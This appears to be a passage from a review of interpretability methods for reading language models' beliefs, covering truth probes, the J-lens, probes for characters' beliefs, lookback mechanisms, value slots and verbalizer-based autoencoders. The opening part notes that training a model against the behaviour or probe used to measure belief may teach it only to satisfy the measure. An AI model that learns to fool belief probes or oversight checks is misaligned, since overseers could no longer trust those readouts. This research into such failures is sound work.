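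This is a useful check on the model's answers, but the J-lens finds what a model is disposed to say. The researchers had removed hedging and references to the true facts from the training documents, so the model may have learned not to say "false" after the tag without learning to treat the fact as true. The trained models also gave these words less weight for false statements outside the tag, which is some evidence of a general effect like this, though the reduction was smaller.

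A later stage of training rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised the scores, but it trained the model directly on the behaviour the researchers used to measure belief. They acknowledge that the model could have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact more strongly. Developers who trained a model to satisfy a truth probe would face a similar problem.

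### What Noor thinks is in the jug

A prompt can also describe several people's beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) published an early study of whether probes can tell these apart. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers gave Mistral-7B each story followed by a statement about the jug. They trained probes on individual attention heads to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would think so.

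| Statement | Noor saw the swap | True in the story | Noor thinks it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jug contains almond milk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The jug contains oat milk | Yes | No | No |
| The jug contains almond milk | No | Yes | No |
| The jug contains oat milk | No | No | Yes |

Many heads contained information about what was true in the story. Probes on most heads predicted what Noor thought no better than chance, but probes on a group in the middle layers were more than 80 percent accurate.

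The second result is more impressive than the first. In stories like this one, a probe could tell whether a statement is true by checking whether it mentions the most recent kind of milk. But Noor's opinion depends on a combination of the other two columns, much as the truth of a statement about Paris depends on both the city's location and whether the statement contains "not". A linear probe could not compute her opinion from separate directions for the two columns, so the heads on which the probes succeeded must have contained something closer to the opinion itself.

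Zhu and colleagues then steered the model while it answered questions about characters' beliefs. Without steering, it was right 95 percent of the time when the character knew the facts and 33 percent of the time when the character was mistaken. Steering along the direction for the character's belief did not help. Steering along the direction for false statements that the character accepts raised accuracy for mistaken characters from 33 to 66 percent, but lowered it for informed characters from 95 to 85 percent. The model may have become better at representing mistaken people, or more willing to choose an answer that was false in the story. The small drop for informed characters suggests that this willingness does not explain the whole improvement.

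Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, extended this approach to models that process video. Their clips show two agents moving between rooms, where a closed door stops an agent from seeing what happens on the other side. Probes on some attention heads could distinguish an agent's perspective from that of an observer who sees everything. But the clips came with text describing what each agent could perceive, so the information in these heads may have come from the text rather than the video.

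Zhu and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they describe what is true in the story as the model's own belief. Noor is fictional, and a model can keep track of what is in her jug without believing anything about a real jug. Their probes separate a character's view from the narrator's, but not the narrator's view from what the model learned in training.

### Looking back for an answer

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) examined how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers such questions. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

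The model does not seem to form a complete record of Carla's belief and carry it forward to the end of the prompt. The researchers found these steps instead:

1. The model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup beside the mark for the drink.
3. When it reads the question, it copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the final position.
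4. Attention uses these to look back for a drink with matching marks, and retrieves that drink's own mark.
5. The model looks back again, using the drink's mark to retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a *lookback*. To test the first lookback, they ran the model on the same story with the two sentences in the opposite order. They then copied the activations at "beer" and "coffee" from that run to the same words in the original run. This kept the words the same but swapped their marks for first and second. Doing this in layers 33 to 38 made the model answer "beer" instead of "coffee".

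This is why a probe's position matters so much. Before the last step, a probe at the final position might detect that the answer is the second drink but not that it is coffee. A probe at the word "coffee" might detect the drink and a mark for the second character, but not the name "Carla". The model can answer correctly even if no single position represents the whole claim that Carla believes the cup contains coffee.

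When a story says that one character can see another, the model adds another lookback to retrieve what the observed character did. An active belief of this kind is partly a procedure that the question triggers. A probe would find the result only at the right position and only after the procedure had finished.

### A value without an owner

Sometimes a prompt gives two answers to the same question, as in the text where Anna believes a red cup is blue. Steele and colleagues use the term *value slot* for the part of the activations that both colours share, and *router* for the mechanism that selects between Anna's colour and the real one at the end of the question.

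The model can fill the slot with a belief stated in the text or one inferred from what Anna saw. In base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, a subspace trained to control one kind of belief had 74 to 97 percent as much effect on the other. Only the inferred beliefs depended on what the character could see. Changing which painter a character had watched changed the model's answer in about 99 percent of cases.

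To test the router, the researchers took part of the activation from the end of a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour. They inserted it at the end of a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. The model instead gave the colour Anna believed the object to be, and never the colour from the other text. The inserted part had therefore changed whose answer the model selected without supplying the answer itself. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the router for beliefs from the activations reduced correct answers about Anna's belief from 96 percent to zero.

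A probe that read only the value slot could therefore be highly accurate about the colour and still miss whose belief it was. This error would be especially easy to overlook if the training examples contained only true statements, because the stated colour would always be the real one.

Probes can also be trained to identify the owner of a belief. In one of the Qwen models, Steele and colleagues trained a probe on the activation at the colour word, and it distinguished perfectly between words from the clause about belief and words from the clause about reality. But the component it read was not the one that selected the answer. The two clauses also use different words, so the probe may have detected traces of the wording. Changing the direction it used might have no effect on whose colour the model reported.

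Beliefs about beliefs seem to work in a similar way. Steele and colleagues found that the model uses the same value slot for what Ben thinks and for what Anna thinks Ben thinks, but a different router for each. They have shown this in only one model so far. If this holds generally, a probe that reads only the slot could not detect how many people's beliefs a claim is nested in.

### Information that a model uses but cannot report

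A model can also hold the same information in two formats and use them for different purposes. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, such as patience or honesty. They trained a probe to identify every character's trait from the activations at the ends of sentences, including sentences about later characters.

An ordinary linear probe has one set of weights for each trait. Bogdan and Lindsey's probe had several sets, called *slots*, and learned which to use at each position. For a character e at position t, its scores for the traits were

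Σ_k α_{e,t,k} W_kᵀh_t,

where W_k contains the weights for slot k and α_{e,t,k} is how much the probe relies on that slot. With one slot, the probe was right 30 percent of the time. With two, it was right 47 percent of the time, and with four, 56 percent. Guessing would give about 7 percent.

The current slot held the trait of the character the text was describing, and the prior slot held the trait of the character before. The two slots' weights were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. If Alice is tall and the next character, Bob, is cool, the activations for Bob represent "cool" in the current slot and "tall" in the prior slot. A probe trained only on the current slot would probably miss "tall" in Bob's activations.

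The researchers then changed what was in each slot and looked at the model's answers:

| Question | Does the model use the current slot? | Does it use the prior slot? |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Yes | Yes |
| Do any neighbouring characters have opposite traits? | Yes | Yes |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | Yes | No |
| What is the tall character's name? | Yes | No |

For the third question, inserting "tall" into Bob's prior slot had almost no effect. If the model could use "tall" wherever it appeared, the insertion should have made it more likely to answer yes. Bogdan and Lindsey cautiously compare this result to blindsight, a condition in which people respond to things they say they cannot see.

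The prior slot complicates the requirement that a model must use a state for it to count as a belief. The model uses the slot when it compares two characters, but not when someone asks about one of them. A researcher who tested only direct questions would conclude that the model never uses this information.

The limitation may not apply to the strongest models. Sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" seem to require a model to connect two people to one word. Qwen3-32B did little better than chance on questions about these sentences, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually answered correctly. Nobody has shown how those two models do it. They might have a more useful prior slot or spread the two facts over neighbouring words.

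Bogdan and Lindsey also looked for a slot that the model reserves for information about itself. They had the user and the assistant take turns describing characters, and in some conversations each described themselves. The model used the same current and prior slots for these self-descriptions as for other characters. The descriptions covered personality traits rather than beliefs, but the result doesn't support the idea that a model keeps information about itself in a separate place where a probe could find it.

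### Descriptions in words

A probe can detect only the distinctions marked by its training labels. If researchers didn't think to label whose belief a statement expresses, they can't use the probe to find out. Methods that turn activations into sentences might show whose belief it is, because a sentence can name the believer, as in "Anna wrongly believes the cup is blue."

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed one such method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two language models. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into a written description, and the *reconstructor* predicts the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both with reinforcement learning to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. They report that the descriptions became more informative during training, even though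 the objective doesn't directly reward explanations that make sense to people.

The obvious risk is *confabulation*, in which the verbalizer writes something plausible that the activation does not contain. For example, given an activation that represents cakes and ovens, the verbalizer might add "at 350°F" because it has learned that this is the usual temperature, although the model under study believes the temperature is 450°F. The reconstruction could still be quite accurate if the rest of the description was right and the temperature was only a small part of the activation.

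The two models could also learn to use words in nonstandard ways. If "apparently" helped the reconstructor recover some feature of punctuation, the verbalizer could learn to write it for that purpose, and a reader might take it as a sign of doubt. A good reconstruction shows that the description as a whole carries information about the activation, but not that each claim in it is true.

Probes are less flexible than methods that produce descriptions in words, but they are easier to check. A truth probe gives one number, which researchers can compare with known labels on thousands of new examples. A description such as "Anna wrongly believes" is a much more specific hypothesis, and researchers would have to test it in the same way, for example by changing Anna's belief in the prompt and seeing whether the description changed.

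### What agreement between methods would add

If a truth probe, the J-lens and a written description all indicated that a model believed something, how much the other two added to the probe's evidence would depend on whether the methods make the same mistakes. Suppose the odds are initially even that the model believes a claim, and each of two methods gives a positive result four times as often for beliefs as for other states. If their errors are independent, two positive results raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94 percent. If the second method always repeats the first one's errors, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

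These methods probably share many errors because they all read activations. If the activation contained the value "blue" but not whose belief it was, all three could detect "blue" and lead us to conclude wrongly that the model believes it. A fourth readout of the same activation would do little to fix this. An intervention or a practical task would be more useful because it tests what the model does with the activation.

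Disagreement between methods can also be informative. Slocum and colleagues' truth probe classified most false facts in a prompt as true, but in Sutradhar and Roger's experiment, the J-lens associated such facts with words like "false". The experiments used different models and prompts, so the results may not conflict. But a single model could produce both results if the probe detected which answer the prompt called for while the J-lens detected the model's doubts about that answer. Running both methods on the same model and prompts would help settle this.

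Implanted facts would allow a stronger test. Researchers could train a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, then give it a story in which Anna thinks the temperature is 400°F and the narrator says it is 300°F. They could ask what Anna thinks, what is true in the story, and what temperature the reader should set on a real oven. Because each source gives a different number, a method that confused the sources would return the wrong number. For the real oven, researchers could compare the readouts with the model's recommendation, then change the relevant activation from 450 to 350. If the recommendation changed to 350 while the answers about Anna and the story stayed the same, that would be good evidence that they had found the model's own belief and not just a number it was tracking.
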